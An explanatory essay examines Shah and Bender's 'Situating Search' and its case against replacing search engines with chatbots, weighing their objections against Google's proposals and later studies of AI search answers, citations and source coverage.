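# Shah and Bender's "Situating Search": the case against replacing search engines with chatbots

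## What plans for search were Shah and Bender answering?

In *Situating Search*, Chirag Shah and Emily M. Bender argue that programs that answer questions in conversation should not replace search engines. Shah is an information scientist at the University of Washington's Information School, and Bender is a computational linguist and linguistics professor at the same university. They presented the paper in March 2022 at CHIIR, an academic conference on how people look for and use information. It is a perspective paper, which means it argues a position from existing scholarship and reports no experiment.

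"Situating Search" appeared eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It responded to three plans that Google had made public in 2021, in a research paper, a stage demonstration and a blog post. Each relied on large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next and can therefore generate text. Shah and Bender's technical objection is that LLMs are unfit as sources because they model the forms of words and not facts. They also object, on conceptual grounds, that receiving a single composed answer harms a person's search for information even when the answer is right. The strength of each objection depends on what Google was proposing, and the most detailed of the three plans was much more careful than the phrase "replacing search with a chatbot" suggests.

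### How a search engine works

Information retrieval is the study of how systems find and rank documents in response to a person's need. A standard search engine works in three steps. Before anyone searches, it builds an index, a table that lists for each word the documents containing it, how often it occurs in each and in what positions. When someone enters a query, the engine looks up the words in the index and retrieves a set of candidate documents. It then scores each candidate for relevance, using signals such as which pages link to which, and sorts them into a ranked list. The person chooses a result, opens it and reads it, and may go back to try different words.

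By 2021 search engines already used language models. A plain index treats words as meaningless tokens, so a search for "car" can miss a page that only says "automobile" unless the engine adds synonyms first. Newer systems convert queries and documents into lists of numbers, with similar numbers for texts with similar meanings, and use neural networks to re-sort the candidates. These additions improved the results without replacing the three steps.

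### One model in place of three steps

In *Rethinking Search* (2021), Donald Metzler, Yi Tay, Dara Bahri and Marc Najork of Google Research proposed removing the separate steps of indexing, retrieving and ranking documents. They argue that people with a question would like to consult an expert, but a search engine gives them a ranked list of possible answers to sift, which puts "a rather significant cognitive burden on the user". Their alternative, model-based information retrieval, is a single model that holds everything in a collection of documents. Training the model replaces building the index, and running it replaces both retrieving and ranking.

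An ordinary language model may learn from its training text that the sky is blue, but it does not learn which document said so. Metzler and colleagues therefore wanted what they call a corpus model, which would learn how words relate to documents and documents to each other, as well as how words relate to words. One option they consider is to give every document an identifier that the model can read and produce as if it were a word. The same model could then perform several tasks, with a label at the start of each request to indicate which one. It would write answers to questions, and when given a document's identifier, it would summarize that document or name related ones. It would also return a list of relevant documents for an ordinary query, so people could still search for documents even though the plan removes the index.

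"Rethinking Search" illustrates its goal by comparing three responses to the query "What are the health benefits and risks of red wine?" A medical search engine returns relevant documents with short extracts. A language model of the time returns a fluent, focused paragraph that seems to settle the matter, but the reader can't tell how authoritative or complete it is. The proposed system would return a coherent answer that lays out the evidence on both sides and cites its sources, much as a good Wikipedia entry links each factual claim to a primary source.

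Metzler and colleagues present the unsourced paragraph as a failure. They call existing language models "dilettantes" whose knowledge is "skin deep". They describe the models as prone to hallucination (producing false statements that read like true ones) and unable to justify what they produce by pointing to a document. They say a good response draws on authoritative sources, makes the origin of its information available whenever possible, guards against bias, represents diverse perspectives and uses language the reader can follow. They cite earlier work by Bender when discussing bias. A note on the paper's first page describes it as a research proposal and "not the roadmap for any Google product or service".

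They also say openly what they did not know how to build. If one component writes the answer and another adds the references afterwards, the references may not match the text. Training a model to do both at once is harder, and nobody had suitable data for it. A web index gains and loses pages constantly, but a model trained on new documents can lose information about old ones, and removing a deleted page's content from the model is harder still. They also use "expert" in a modest sense, to mean a system whose output matches a human expert's in quality, "with or without actual 'understanding'". They think real understanding is likely to require artificial general intelligence and leave it out of scope.

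The two groups are closer on sources than they appear, at least in what they aspire to. They disagree much more about the ranked list of results. Metzler and colleagues see having to choose among results as a burden that better technology should remove. Shah and Bender doubt that getting a person to relevant information as fast as possible is the only or the most important goal of a search system.

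### LaMDA and MUM

Google itself announced the other two plans in May 2021, in much less detail. One involved LaMDA ("Language Model for Dialogue Applications"), a language model that Google had trained on conversations. At Google I/O, its annual developer event, Google had LaMDA converse as the planet Pluto and then as a paper airplane, as Tech Brew reported in *Google I/O included a conversation with Pluto* (2021). In its *LaMDA* announcement, Google emphasized whether a reply is sensible and specific in its context, and conceded that sticking to facts is "something language models often struggle with". LaMDA was not a search engine, but 9to5Google reported at the time that Google was working toward using the technology in Search, as well as in its Assistant and its office software. Google's researchers later trained LaMDA to call an external retrieval system during a conversation to ground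 its replies, which Google Research described in its *LaMDA* post as very early work.

Google intended MUM (Multitask Unified Model) for search from the start. In Google's *MUM* announcement, Pandu Nayak, then the vice president in charge of Search, describes someone who has hiked Mount Adams, wants to hike Mount Fuji next fall and wants to know what to do differently to prepare. With a search engine, this takes many separate queries about each mountain's elevation, fall temperatures, trail difficulty and the right gear. Google had found that people issue eight queries on average for such complex tasks. A hiking expert could answer in one conversation, and MUM was meant to bring Search closer to that. An answer using MUM might include the facts that the two mountains are roughly the same elevation but that fall is the rainy season on Mount Fuji, so a waterproof jacket could be useful, along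 with links to articles, videos and images on the web. In a second example, the hiker photographs a pair of boots and asks whether they are suitable. Google had already begun internal pilots, according to a post on Google's Canadian blog (2021).

Shah and Bender refer to *Rethinking Search*, LaMDA and MUM together as "the Google proposals". They acknowledge that these were not one unified plan and that the details of each were sketchy, but they group them because all three have an interface built around a conversational agent and rely on large language models at the core. The grouping seems reasonable for the interface, but it hides a difference over sources. *Rethinking Search* makes references a condition of a good answer and MUM was supposed to link to further reading, while Google's announcement of LaMDA doesn't mention sources. An objection to unsourced answers therefore applies more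 strongly to LaMDA than to the other two.

### What the hiker does with eight queries

Three terms from information science recur in the dispute, and the Mount Fuji example illustrates each. Provenance is where information comes from and who stands behind it. A ranked list shows this imperfectly through the title and address of each result, so the hiker can see that one page belongs to a park authority and another to a shop that sells jackets. Information literacy is the ability to find, compare and judge sources, which includes knowing that the shop has a reason to recommend the jacket. Sense-making is building one's own understanding of a subject by refining the question and relating sources to each other. The hiker refines the question when she looks up the elevation, comes across a remark about the fall rains and then searches for waterproof gear.

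In its announcement, Google treats the eight queries as an inconvenience. Shah and Bender argue that they are part of the value of searching, because people learn about a topic while looking for information about it. Both could be true of the same queries, and no one had measured how much of the hiker's effort was learning rather than tedium.

### A middle course from Stanford

Shah and Bender were not the first to object to *Rethinking Search*. In July 2021 the computer scientists Omar Khattab and Matei Zaharia and the linguist Christopher Potts, all of Stanford University, proposed an alternative in *A Moderate Proposal for Radically Better AI-powered Web Search*, published by HAI, the university's institute for AI. They worried about whether people could trust a language model's answers. Suppose that someone asks a model when Stanford was founded and gets the answer "1891". The person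 doubts it and asks for the source, and the model outputs the name of the university's "About" page. The model generated that name in the same way as the year, so the citation is no more trustworthy than the answer, and the person must still find the page to check. Stanford was founded in 1885, but its first students enrolled in 1891, which is presumably how the wrong answer could arise.

Khattab, Potts and Zaharia proposed a different use for language models. In their design, which they call neural information retrieval, a language model converts each document and query into numbers. A scoring function compares these numbers to rank the documents, and another component picks out the passages relevant to the question. The design keeps an index, but in a form that captures meaning better. The system may also compose an answer, provided that every statement in it is linked to a page. In their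 example, a user asks which most valuable player of a game umpired by Red Flaherty later entered the Baseball Hall of Fame. The reply would name Sandy Koufax and give separate links for his election in 1972, his award in the 1965 World Series and Flaherty's role as an umpire there, so that a reader could check each step.

They also had practical reasons. When a web page changes, an engine of this kind recomputes one entry, in milliseconds. A model that stores the web's contents internally needs retraining, and training GPT-3, the best-known model of the day, had probably cost more than $10 million. They wrote that removing a fact from a model was infeasible, whereas a page is easy to remove from an index. Their own system, Baleen, had raised accuracy on HoVer, a test that requires combining information from several pages, from 15% to 57%. That is a large gain, but Baleen still failed more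 than four times in ten, so users would need to check its answers, which was their point about links.

This design largely meets the technical objection, because readers can check the model's claims against the linked sources. It does less to meet the conceptual objection, because the baseball fan still receives a finished answer, and three links in a sentence may not serve the same purpose as a page of results.

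### How far the change has gone

Google's search page now routinely includes generated answers. AI Overviews are summaries that appear above the ordinary results, and AI Mode lets users search through conversation. These products are built more like the Stanford design than the single model of *Rethinking Search*, because they retrieve web pages and then have a language model write from them. But users see something close to the third red wine panel, a composed answer with references.

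Google says AI Overviews have over 2.5 billion monthly users, PC Gamer reported in *AI Mode has been a revelation, our biggest upgrade to Search ever*. In his *Q2 2026 earnings call* remarks (2026) in July, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI Mode had more than one billion monthly users and that the AI features in Search were sending billions of clicks to websites every week. He did not say how many searches those clicks came from, so the figure doesn't show how often people click through from an answer to a source.

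In an outside measurement, *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran 11,500 queries through Google in December 2025. An AI Overview appeared for 51.5% of the 5,000 queries that best represent what real users type. The rate was 94.6% for complex questions taken from Reddit and 17.4% for short product searches of the sort people enter on Amazon. Overviews were also more common for longer queries and for those phrased as questions. The Mount Fuji query is long, informational and phrased as a question, so it is the type for which Google is most likely to put a generated answer first.

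The share may well have risen since. On Google's third-quarter call in October 2026, Pichai said the company was merging AI Overviews, AI Mode and traditional Search into one experience, as Kanchwala reported in *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search*. Pichai also said that users were asking longer, more detailed questions, that AI Mode queries were about three times as long as traditional ones, and that the number of queries was growing faster than at any time in five years.

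Some people have stopped using search engines and ask ChatGPT or another chatbot instead. Grossman and colleagues point out that people choose to open a chatbot, whereas Google shows its AI overview by default. A user who wants only the list of results must add "-AI" to the query or find the "Web" tab for each search.

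## Why do they say a chat answer cannot replace a list of sources?

Shah and Bender consider the conceptual objection more important than the technical one. They don't lay it out as a formal argument, but its steps are roughly these:

Premise 1: People search in order to explore a subject, carry out tasks and learn, as well as to look up facts.

"Situating Search" argues that people need to see a range of sources when they explore, carry out tasks or learn, so they can compare the sources and revise their questions.

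Premise 3: A single composed answer hides the range.

Shah and Bender conclude that, for anything beyond lookup, a system that composes a single answer is a poor replacement for a search engine, even when the answer is correct.

Bender (2024), in *Information literacy and chatbots as search*, uses an example to show what searchers would lose even if a chatbot's answers were correct. Someone enters a medical question into a search engine and gets links to a local university medical center, the health website WebMD, the television doctor Dr. Oz and a forum for people with similar medical problems. The searcher can judge how reliable each source is and, over many searches, learn what to expect from it. Getting an answer from a chatbot removes the chance to practice this. The forum also connects the searcher with people going through the same thing, which Bender calls "priceless" and which an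 answer can't replace.

### More than looking things up

Information scientists defended the first premise long before chatbots rivalled search engines. Marchionini (2006), in *Exploratory Search*, divided search into lookup, learning and investigation. Lookup returns a discrete item, such as a name, a number or a particular file. Learning takes repeated searches, and people spend much of that time comparing results and rewording their queries to find out what the key terms cover. Investigation may take a very long time and aims at analysis and evaluation, sometimes at discovering what nobody yet knows. Marchionini thought lookup suited turn-taking, in which the person asks and the system returns a result, but that learning and investigation required the person to take part continuously.

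Shah and Bender distinguish lookup from other kinds of search by asking whether "Let me google that for you" would be a fitting, if rude, reply. It fits when someone asks how tall Mount Fuji is, but it would be strange when someone asks how to prepare for climbing it. People doing exploratory searches often don't know the field or how to reach their goal, and what they find changes what they look for next.

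Marchionini's essay also gives a reason to doubt that a ranked list of links is good for exploration, even if a chatbot is bad for it. Investigators want to find as many relevant documents as possible, and he wrote that web search engines served them poorly because designers had tuned the engines to put a few precise hits on the first page. He wanted new interfaces with previews, sliders and categories to browse.

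### Sixteen strategies and twenty intentions

To compare kinds of searching more systematically, Shah and Bender use a framework from Belkin, Cool and colleagues (1995), in *Cases, Scripts, and Information-Seeking Strategies*. It describes what a searcher is doing by four two-way choices:

- The method is either searching for a known item or scanning through a set of items.
- The goal is either selecting an item or learning about the items and the collection.
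- The mode of retrieval is specification if the person can state what they want, and recognition if they will know it when they see it.
- The resource is either information itself or meta-information, which describes the items (who published a page, for instance).

Four choices with two options each give 16 combinations, called information seeking strategies (ISS). People switch between these strategies within one search. Someone buying a mattress may scan a shop's website with no idea of prices or materials, and an hour later filter the same site for a firm mattress under $800. Shah and Bender complain that the Google proposals don't account for these shifts.

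They then take 20 search intentions that Matthew Mitsui and colleagues compiled and assign each to the strategy it fits best. All 20 fall under just five strategies.

| Strategy | Combination | Example | Intentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISS-5 | Scanning, selecting, recognition, information | Browsing mattresses to find the best one | 8 |
| ISS-15 | Searching, selecting, specification, information | Looking up a known item | 5 |
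| ISS-7 | Scanning, selecting, specification, information | Filtering TV stands by price and size | 3 |
| ISS-2 | Scanning, learning, recognition, meta-information | Finding out who helps tenants facing eviction | 2 |
| ISS-13 | Searching, selecting, recognition, information | Using results to work out which advice nurse to call | 2 |

Shah and Bender grant that a chatbot would seem to serve ISS-15 well, but ISS-15 covers only five of the 20 intentions. Even there, they warn of danger, citing an example from Emily Dinan and colleagues in which a person taking the opioid OxyContin asks a chatbot how many drinks they can have that night. A confident wrong answer with no source to check could endanger the person, even though the question looks like a simple lookup.

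The count of five in 20 is weak evidence. Shah and Bender say the mapping rests on their "own subjective interpretation", and some of it is debatable. They put "Obtain Part" and "Obtain Whole" under ISS-13, the strategy for people who are still working out what they need, although the names suggest plain retrieval. Moving both to ISS-15 would raise the count to seven. The table also counts kinds of intention, not searches, so if most searches are lookups, a chatbot that only handled lookups would still serve most searches. The paper works through scenarios for only five of the 16 strategies, whereas Shah told UW News (2022) that a language model would fail in most of the 16.

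People use chatbots for more than looking things up. *Taxonomy of User Needs and Actions* (2025), which classifies requests to chatbots, includes requests for games similar to Minecraft and for different perspectives on climate change. This supports the first premise, but it also means that some people find chatbots useful for exploring.

### The tenant facing eviction

In the ISS-2 scenario, a tenant wants to know what help exists and types "Who can help me avoid being evicted?" The relevant web pages come from state and local governments, religious and secular non-profits, and organizations that exploit people in trouble. Shah and Bender expect the system in *Rethinking Search* to compose text from any combination of these pages and attach a link or two.

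They see two faults in that response. Nothing in the design guarantees that the linked page supports the text. More importantly for this scenario, the tenant doesn't see the range of organizations and so can't tell what help is available. A tenant who sees only a paragraph about a city program may never learn that a legal charity exists, or that some offers of help are traps.

The unreliable link is a fault of the technology, but the missing range is a matter of design, since a chatbot doesn't have to answer in a single paragraph. It can list a dozen organizations by type, link to each and warn about the predatory ones. For a frightened tenant who has never dealt with any of them, this might be safer than a results page on which a predatory firm's title looks much like a charity's. But the tenant then depends on the chatbot to choose the categories and identify the predatory organizations,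 and has little way of noticing one that it left out. Shah and Bender's objection still applies in a weaker form, because a list in a chat answer preserves the range only as far as the chatbot's selection is sound.

### The advice nurse

The ISS-13 scenario comes from Bender's experience, which she described to UW News. In March 2020, a friend needed medical attention but was wary of catching COVID-19 in an emergency room. Bender searched Google for a 24-hour advice nurse, saw snippets from several websites, and forwarded a University of Washington number. The friend's medical plan wasn't compatible with that service. After a long time on hold, the friend reached a nurse who couldn't help.

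"Situating Search" compares three ways of handling a request for the phone number of such a nurse. A human specialist, such as a librarian, might know from earlier inquiries that the answer depends on the person's healthcare provider and insurance, and would ask about them. A standard search engine would return several results whose web addresses name different organizations, so the user would have at least a chance of noticing that the organization matters. A chatbot would probably produce digits that look like a phone number, possibly one that isn't on any of the pages, and might link to an unrelated nurse service.

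Shah and Bender base their explanation on the word "you". Many healthcare providers' websites tell readers that "you" can call a nurse at any hour. Only the context shows that "you" means the provider's own patients, so a model that learns from the sentences alone will repeat the offer without saying that it is only for those patients. Shah and Bender thought a chatbot would need "science-fiction level advances in technology" to be a better substitute for the human specialist.

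That prediction no longer holds. A chatbot can now ask which insurer the caller has before it gives a number, and then search that insurer's website. In the original incident, Bender was reading extracts that Google had copied from web pages, not a chatbot's answer. She could see which institution the number belonged to, and she was right that it was reputable. But she didn't see that the line wouldn't help every caller, and she couldn't learn that from knowing the source. She said that a page of plain links would have made the different plans quick to identify, which is plausible but untested. The failure came from showing an answer without first establishing the condition it depended on. Any interface can do this, and a chatbot that asks first is one way to avoid it.

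### Finality, range and dead ends

Shah and Bender conclude that chat makes searching less flexible, and they give three reasons. They admit the conclusion is counterintuitive, since asking a question in ordinary language seems freer than picking keywords.

One reason is that a direct answer suggests there is nothing more to look into, even when the question itself is at fault. In 2021 Google responded to the query "What is the ugliest language in India?" by naming Kannada, which it said about 40 million people in southern India speak. Google India apologized within hours of the complaints, according to The News Minute's *Google India apologises for Kannada being search result for 'ugliest language'*. The question falsely presupposes that one of India's languages is the ugliest. In conversation, someone who answers such a question without challenging it implicitly accepts the presupposition.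 Bender told UW News that a person would more likely respond, "What do you mean?"

Here too, the answer came from a web page snippet and not a language model, so the example counts against interfaces that put an answer first. Bender said in the same interview that a language model can't take issue with a question that nobody should have asked. Current chatbots can object to such questions, and often do. A ranked list would have linked to the page with the insult without challenging the question.

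The wording of an answer can make it seem more final. In *Answer Bubbles*, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) put 11,000 real search queries to several systems and counted tentative words such as "maybe" and "perhaps". These made up 2.5% of the text when GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, answered from memory, 1.5% when it could search the web, and 1.0% in Google's AI Overviews. But words that express certainty also became rarer, at 1.0%, 0.7% and 0.5% in the same order. The answers were therefore plainer rather than more emphatic, and a model that has just retrieved a relevant page may have less reason to hedge.

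Shah and Bender's third premise is that a chat answer hides the range of sources. Huang and colleagues found nine or ten ordinary results on Google's first page, but an average of seven references in an AI Overview and a median of three in GPT-4o-mini's answers. Google's AI Overviews have since come to show many more sources. For *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search*, Li, Guan and colleagues (2026) collected Google's results for 499 English queries in June and July 2026. AI Overviews appeared for 97.0% of the queries and displayed an average of 16.7 different web domains each, more than a traditional first page could. The premise therefore no longer holds for Google as a claim about how many sources a user can see.

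Metzler and colleagues had proposed giving a range of answers to controversial questions. Shah and Bender replied that readers need to know not only that several viewpoints exist, but also how much support each has and what kinds of documents support it. Seventeen domain names beside a paragraph don't provide that, and neither do ten links. Shah and Bender call the way search engines show misinformation side by side with credible sources "clearly insufficient".

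The kinds of sources matter as well as their number. Social media and forums made up 13.4% of the ordinary Google results that Huang and colleagues collected, 8.5% of the citations in AI Overviews and 0.1% of those from GPT-4o-mini. When the systems cited such pages, their summaries made disproportionately little use of them. Bender's medical searcher could therefore get a well-sourced answer and never come across the patients' forum.

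The remaining reason is that a false answer is harder to recover from than a bad search result. A user can leave a bad result and try the next one, but after accepting an invented fact, they may base further searches on it. This repeats the technical objection, which weakens as models make fewer mistakes.

### Do people use the list this way?

The second premise depends on people comparing the sources they see. Shah and Bender draw on Smith and Rieh's *Knowledge-Context in Search Systems* (2019). Smith and Rieh want search engines to encourage people to compare, evaluate and differentiate between sources, but they wrote their paper because ordinary results pages do so little to encourage this. They write that many users trust the facts on the page or click the top results with little effort to compare. Studies of American university students found that even those who had learned these skills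 rarely used them. Smith and Rieh proposed adding more information about authors, publishers and citations to the results page.

In the UW News interview, Shah said that most people don't know how to do their own research, and that for them it means typing keywords into Google and clicking on whatever confirms their biases. Bender's lecture slides, *Don't Try to Get Answers from a Stochastic Parrot* (2024), hint at another difficulty, since the range of sources in a list also depends on how the search engine ranks them. The slides use the question "How can you treat club foot?" to show how a searcher can put different sources in context, but a note explains that the last source turned up only after "herbs -hospital" was added to the query.

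So a list lets people judge the sources, and some people do. That is a real advantage over an answer that doesn't let them, but it is smaller than the medical example makes it seem.

### Asking where the results come from

Shah and Bender make a related argument about bias. Safiya Noble, an internet studies scholar, had documented Google searches for "Black girls" that returned pages of links to pornography. Language models also absorb prejudices from their training text, and Shah and Bender expected that putting them at the center of search would amplify more of these prejudices and make them harder to notice. A user looking at a results page can ask where the results come from, what the engine left off the first page and what it never indexed. A chatbot gives one answer that has no identifiable author and seems to draw on everything, so the user has less to question.

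Noble's evidence came from results pages, so a list doesn't prevent this harm. Shah and Bender acknowledge this, noting that a person who sees a page full of stereotypes may conclude that everyone believes them. They claim only that a list gives more clues to someone who is already suspicious. A chat answer with links restores some of those clues, but it can't show how the model combined the pages or how the model's training affected the wording.

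### What they wanted instead

Shah and Bender expected companies to use chatbots in search despite their warnings, so they proposed safeguards. Users should be able to learn about a system's limitations, its potential for bias, the documents and training data behind it, the economic forces that shape its results, and how to seek redress. This would require documentation, better interface design and regulation.

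Shah and Bender also described a search system they would prefer, which would support all 16 strategies and all 20 intentions and let people move easily between strategies. It would show where its information comes from and how it ranked or combined that information, and it would help users become more information literate. It could be one system or a suite of tools. It would be free of economic structures that let commercial interests pass themselves off as objective information. They point out that societies have often run information systems as public goods, and they regard corporate control as the exception.

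Shah and Bender concede that no search engine of the time met all these criteria. The commercial criterion is not a reason to prefer links over chat, because advertising paid for Google's ranked list long before Google added generated answers. Bender replied in her 2024 newsletter that chatbots don't solve this problem and bring new ones. The requirement that a system support every strategy is also hard to apply, because the paper gives no test for whether a system does.

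Shah and Bender don't rule out conversation. They want the system to learn about a person's task partly through "dialogue with the user", and to carry what it learns from one exchange into the next. Belkin and colleagues had designed the 16 strategies together with "dialogue structures for information seeking", and built both into a prototype called MERIT. Almost 20 years later, in *Applying an information-seeking dialogue model in an interactive information retrieval system*, Yuan and Belkin (2014) tested a system that used a dialogue structure to support several strategies. Participants who followed the predicted steps finished their tasks in fewer moves, although many didn't follow them for one of the two types of task. The results show that the framework is compatible with dialogue, but they don't vindicate ChatGPT, because these structures guided people through a search and didn't write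 answers for them. Shah and Bender object to the single answer that takes the place of a search. Many people don't use chatbots that way. In *The New Shape of Search*, Iannelli and Ai (2026) analyzed data from February 2026 for the company Scrunch AI and found that 37.1% of chatbot sessions had other web use between the chat messages or both before and after them, while 34.1% had no other web use.

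## Do better models and cited sources answer the objection?

The technical objection in "Situating Search" comes from an earlier argument about meaning. In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), Bender and Koller (2020) argued that a system trained only on the form of language can't learn its meaning. They treat a language as a system of signs, each pairing a form, such as a written word, with a meaning. Someone who already knows the pairs can work back from the form to the meaning, but learning the pairs requires access to both halves. A language model's training text contains only the forms.

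Their best-known illustration is an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two stranded people who write to each other in English. The octopus is good at statistics and learns to predict replies well enough to impersonate one of them. But it has never seen the things they write about, so when the other person is facing an angry bear and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus can't give a useful answer.

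Shah and Bender apply the argument to search. They say a language model has no store of information to put into words, so it produces plausible strings of text and the reader supplies the meaning. They accept that such models can be "extremely useful components of larger systems", but not that the models are trustworthy sources.

Bender had made the same argument in 2021 in "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", written with the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and others. That paper describes a language model as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" without reference to meaning. It covers the risks of large models in general, including the narrow view of the world they absorb from the web. "Situating Search" focuses on their use in search and adds a criticism of the interface that would apply to any model.

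Martin Potthast, Matthias Hagen and Benno Stein had criticized the interface in a 2020 paper on the problems with direct answers, the short replies that search engines were already showing above their links. Hagen told MIT Technology Review that the answer to most questions is "It depends", which is hard to get across to someone searching. Stein said that even perfect technology wouldn't give perfect answers. Shah and Bender connected this worry to the range of strategies people use when they search.

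### What the proofs of 2026 refute

Metzler and colleagues listed reasoning about arithmetic, geography and time among the problems their plan still had to solve. Shah and Bender replied that treating such reasoning as an unsolved problem was "a category error", because nothing in the design of a language model handles it. They argued that a model that got such a task right had only happened to assemble suitable strings from its training data, and that "no reasoning is involved". In her November 2024 newsletter, Bender still held that when a language model used for search gives correct output, "this is just by chance".

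In October 2026 an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture on which computer scientists had built many other results. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can be set to meet every condition on a list, where each condition involves three variables. Trying all the assignments takes about 2ⁿ steps. Under the hypothesis, the running time of any algorithm for 3-SAT must grow at least as fast as exp(cn) for some fixed c above zero. Aaronson (2026) gives the running time of the model's algorithm as roughly exp(n/√log n). Since √log n grows without limit, this eventually falls below exp(cn) however small c is. Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) covered the result on the blog *Computational Complexity* under the title "The Exponential Time Refutation". The proof came with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

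The model can't have produced the proof by luck, because the checker would have rejected it if a single step were invalid. It also can't have copied the result, because the people who wrote its training text didn't have it. The "category error" charge has therefore failed as a claim about what language models can do.

Bender may still be right in a weaker sense of "by chance", since training a model to predict the next word rewards likely text whether or not it is true. She makes this point in answer to the objection that search engines also rely on statistics. A system trained to rank documents is used to rank documents, she argues, whereas one trained to produce plausible text is presented as answering questions. But training that doesn't specifically reward truth can still produce true answers very often, and developers now add further training on human ratings and on problems with checkable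 answers. The newsletter also discusses a system that is right 95% of the time, and chance alone would be unlikely to produce that accuracy.

Bender's position has changed little. Her encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence* (Bender, 2026), dated January 2026, before these proofs, compares today's chatbots to ELIZA, a 1966 program that used simple rules to turn people's statements into questions. She writes that the new systems are more complex but are still fundamentally "only manipulating linguistic form". People make sense of language by imagining the mind behind it, even when there is none. She suggests that claims about "reasoning" may arise the same way, when a model outputs likely words and the people testing it interpret them as reasoning. That explanation doesn't work for a Lean proof, because the proof is checked by a program that doesn't rely on a charitable interpretation.

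Whether language models understand meaning is still an open philosophical question. A proof checker also manipulates symbols by rule, and formal mathematics is the one subject where getting the form right is enough to be right. Bender could accept the proof and deny that the model understood it. Someone else could reply that finding a new algorithm for 3-SAT is about as good a sign of understanding it as anyone could ask for. The essay *To Dissect an Octopus* traces the dispute to a 2018 Twitter argument and says the dispute has caused "sometimes outright confusion".

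Whether a language model has access to meaning matters less to someone who is searching. A thermometer, for example, reports the temperature reliably without understanding heat. To show that a model without access to meaning is not a trustworthy source, Shah and Bender need evidence about how often its answers are wrong. Their argument that models learn only from linguistic form doesn't supply that evidence.

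A chatbot's success in mathematics does not show that its search answers are reliable. Bender said similarly that programmers can catch many errors by running the code, and that a system's skill at code gives it no credibility on other kinds of question. No automatic check can confirm that a nurse line accepts a particular patient's insurance. The reliability of search answers has to be judged by examining the answers themselves.

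### Does running a search first solve it?

The most common technical remedy is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system runs a search and a language model writes an answer from the documents it found. Bender gives three reasons why this isn't enough. The summary may add material that isn't in the documents or omit something important, and readers will find omissions especially hard to notice. A summary also discourages people from opening the links. And the system still presents every question as having an answer that the computer can give, which is the conceptual objection again.

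Memon and West (2024), in *Search engines post-ChatGPT*, found a case of the first fault. In November 2023 they entered the unfinished query "problems with abort" into Google's experimental AI search. The answer put the risk of infection four times higher after an abortion and cited The Texas Tribune. The newspaper had reported the opposite, that among women whose waters had broken too early, the risk was higher for those who continued the pregnancy than for those who ended it. The cited article was genuine and relevant, and much of the answer's wording came from it, so only a reader who opened it could have discovered the error.

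Memon and West also report an earlier test in which Liu and colleagues examined four AI search engines, including Bing's chatbot and Perplexity. On average, citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences, and 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to. These figures support Bender's point for the first generation of these products, but we can't use them to estimate the error rate of a system built on a 2026 model.

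More recent studies have mostly measured which sources the systems show. In the largest, *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (2025), Zhang, Ye and colleagues put 55,936 queries to ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity, Grok, Google's AI Mode and Microsoft's Copilot Search, and to ordinary Google and Bing. The queries came from trending topics in July and August 2025, questions Google suggested about those topics, and controversial questions from Quora.

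The AI engines linked to an average of 4.3 pages per answer, compared with 10.3 on a first page of ordinary search results. Grok cited no websites in 82% of its answers, and Gemini cited none in 38%. Across all the queries, though, the AI engines cited many sites that Google and Bing had left off the first page. Of all the domains in the study, 37% appeared only in AI answers, and the AI engines' citations were slightly less concentrated on a few sites than the ordinary results were.

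The AI engines' sources were no more credible than those of the ordinary engines. Zhang and colleagues measured credibility with a service that rates news outlets, and Gemini scored lowest, partly because 41% of its rated citations were to Wikipedia, which the service places slightly below the middle of its scale. But Metzler and colleagues had used a good Wikipedia entry as an example of good sourcing, so the low score may reflect the service's rating of Wikipedia as much as the quality of Gemini's sources.

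Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI*, compared Google's ranked results with five AI systems on 4,706 queries. Of the domains that AI Overviews used, 53% were missing from Google's top ten results and 27% were missing from the top hundred. But both kinds of search covered about the same share of the topics that the researchers identified for each query, and the first five ranked results were usually enough to match an AI answer's coverage. On the queries where the engines agreed least, which were often vague or ambiguous, the ranked results covered 67% of the topics and AI Overviews covered 55%.

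The same study found two weaknesses that a count of links would miss. First, the AI systems' answers were unstable. When Kirsten and colleagues repeated questions that called for a yes, a no or a mixed answer, the verdict changed within five minutes for 9% to 27% of them, depending on the system and its settings. Google's AI Overview first gave the answer that the Spanish province of Soria doesn't border Navarre, and five minutes later that it does. Second, the answers showed less disagreement than ordinary search results. The top ten results all agreed for only 16% of these questions, so a reader of the list would usually see some conflict. The AI systems gave a mixed answer 26% of the time and a yes or a no otherwise. This is good evidence for Shah and Bender's claim that a composed answer hides how opinions differ, although two of the five systems ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

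Retrieval also can't help if the system doesn't use it. When asked for the boxer Ricky Hatton's cause of death, a version of GPT-4o that controlled when to search answered that he was alive.

The effect on sources also depends on who is asking. Kerche, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Web search in Latin America*, sent questions about 1,901 news events in nine countries to three search engines and four language models. For people searching from their own country in their own language, only 41.3% of the news outlets in search engine results were domestic, and the language models' share was 3.6 to 11.6 percentage points lower. For questions in English about a single country, every model drew on a narrower set of outlets than the search engines did. Results in local languages were mixed, with Grok drawing on a wider set than the search engines. The models were old by the time the study appeared,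 but a newer model that writes better answers won't necessarily choose more local sources.

None of these three comparisons tests whether the cited pages support the text. They show that RAG answers part of the objection by giving readers sources to inspect, but that readers can't take the links as a fair sample of what a search would have found.

### Right 95 times in 100

Bender also argues that a system that is right 95% of the time is "arguably more dangerous" than one that is right 50% of the time, because people will trust it more and be less able to catch the remaining errors.

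A more accurate system can do more harm than a weaker one only if people leave far more of its answers unchecked. Take a hypothetical case in which people ask each system 100 questions, and the weaker system makes 50 errors and the better one makes 5. Suppose that checking an answer always exposes an error, and that people are as likely to check a right answer as a wrong one. The number of errors that get through is then the number of errors multiplied by the share of answers left unchecked. The better system therefore does more harm only if its unchecked share is more than ten times the weaker system's. Since that share can't exceed 100%, people would have to check more than 90% of the weaker system's answers.

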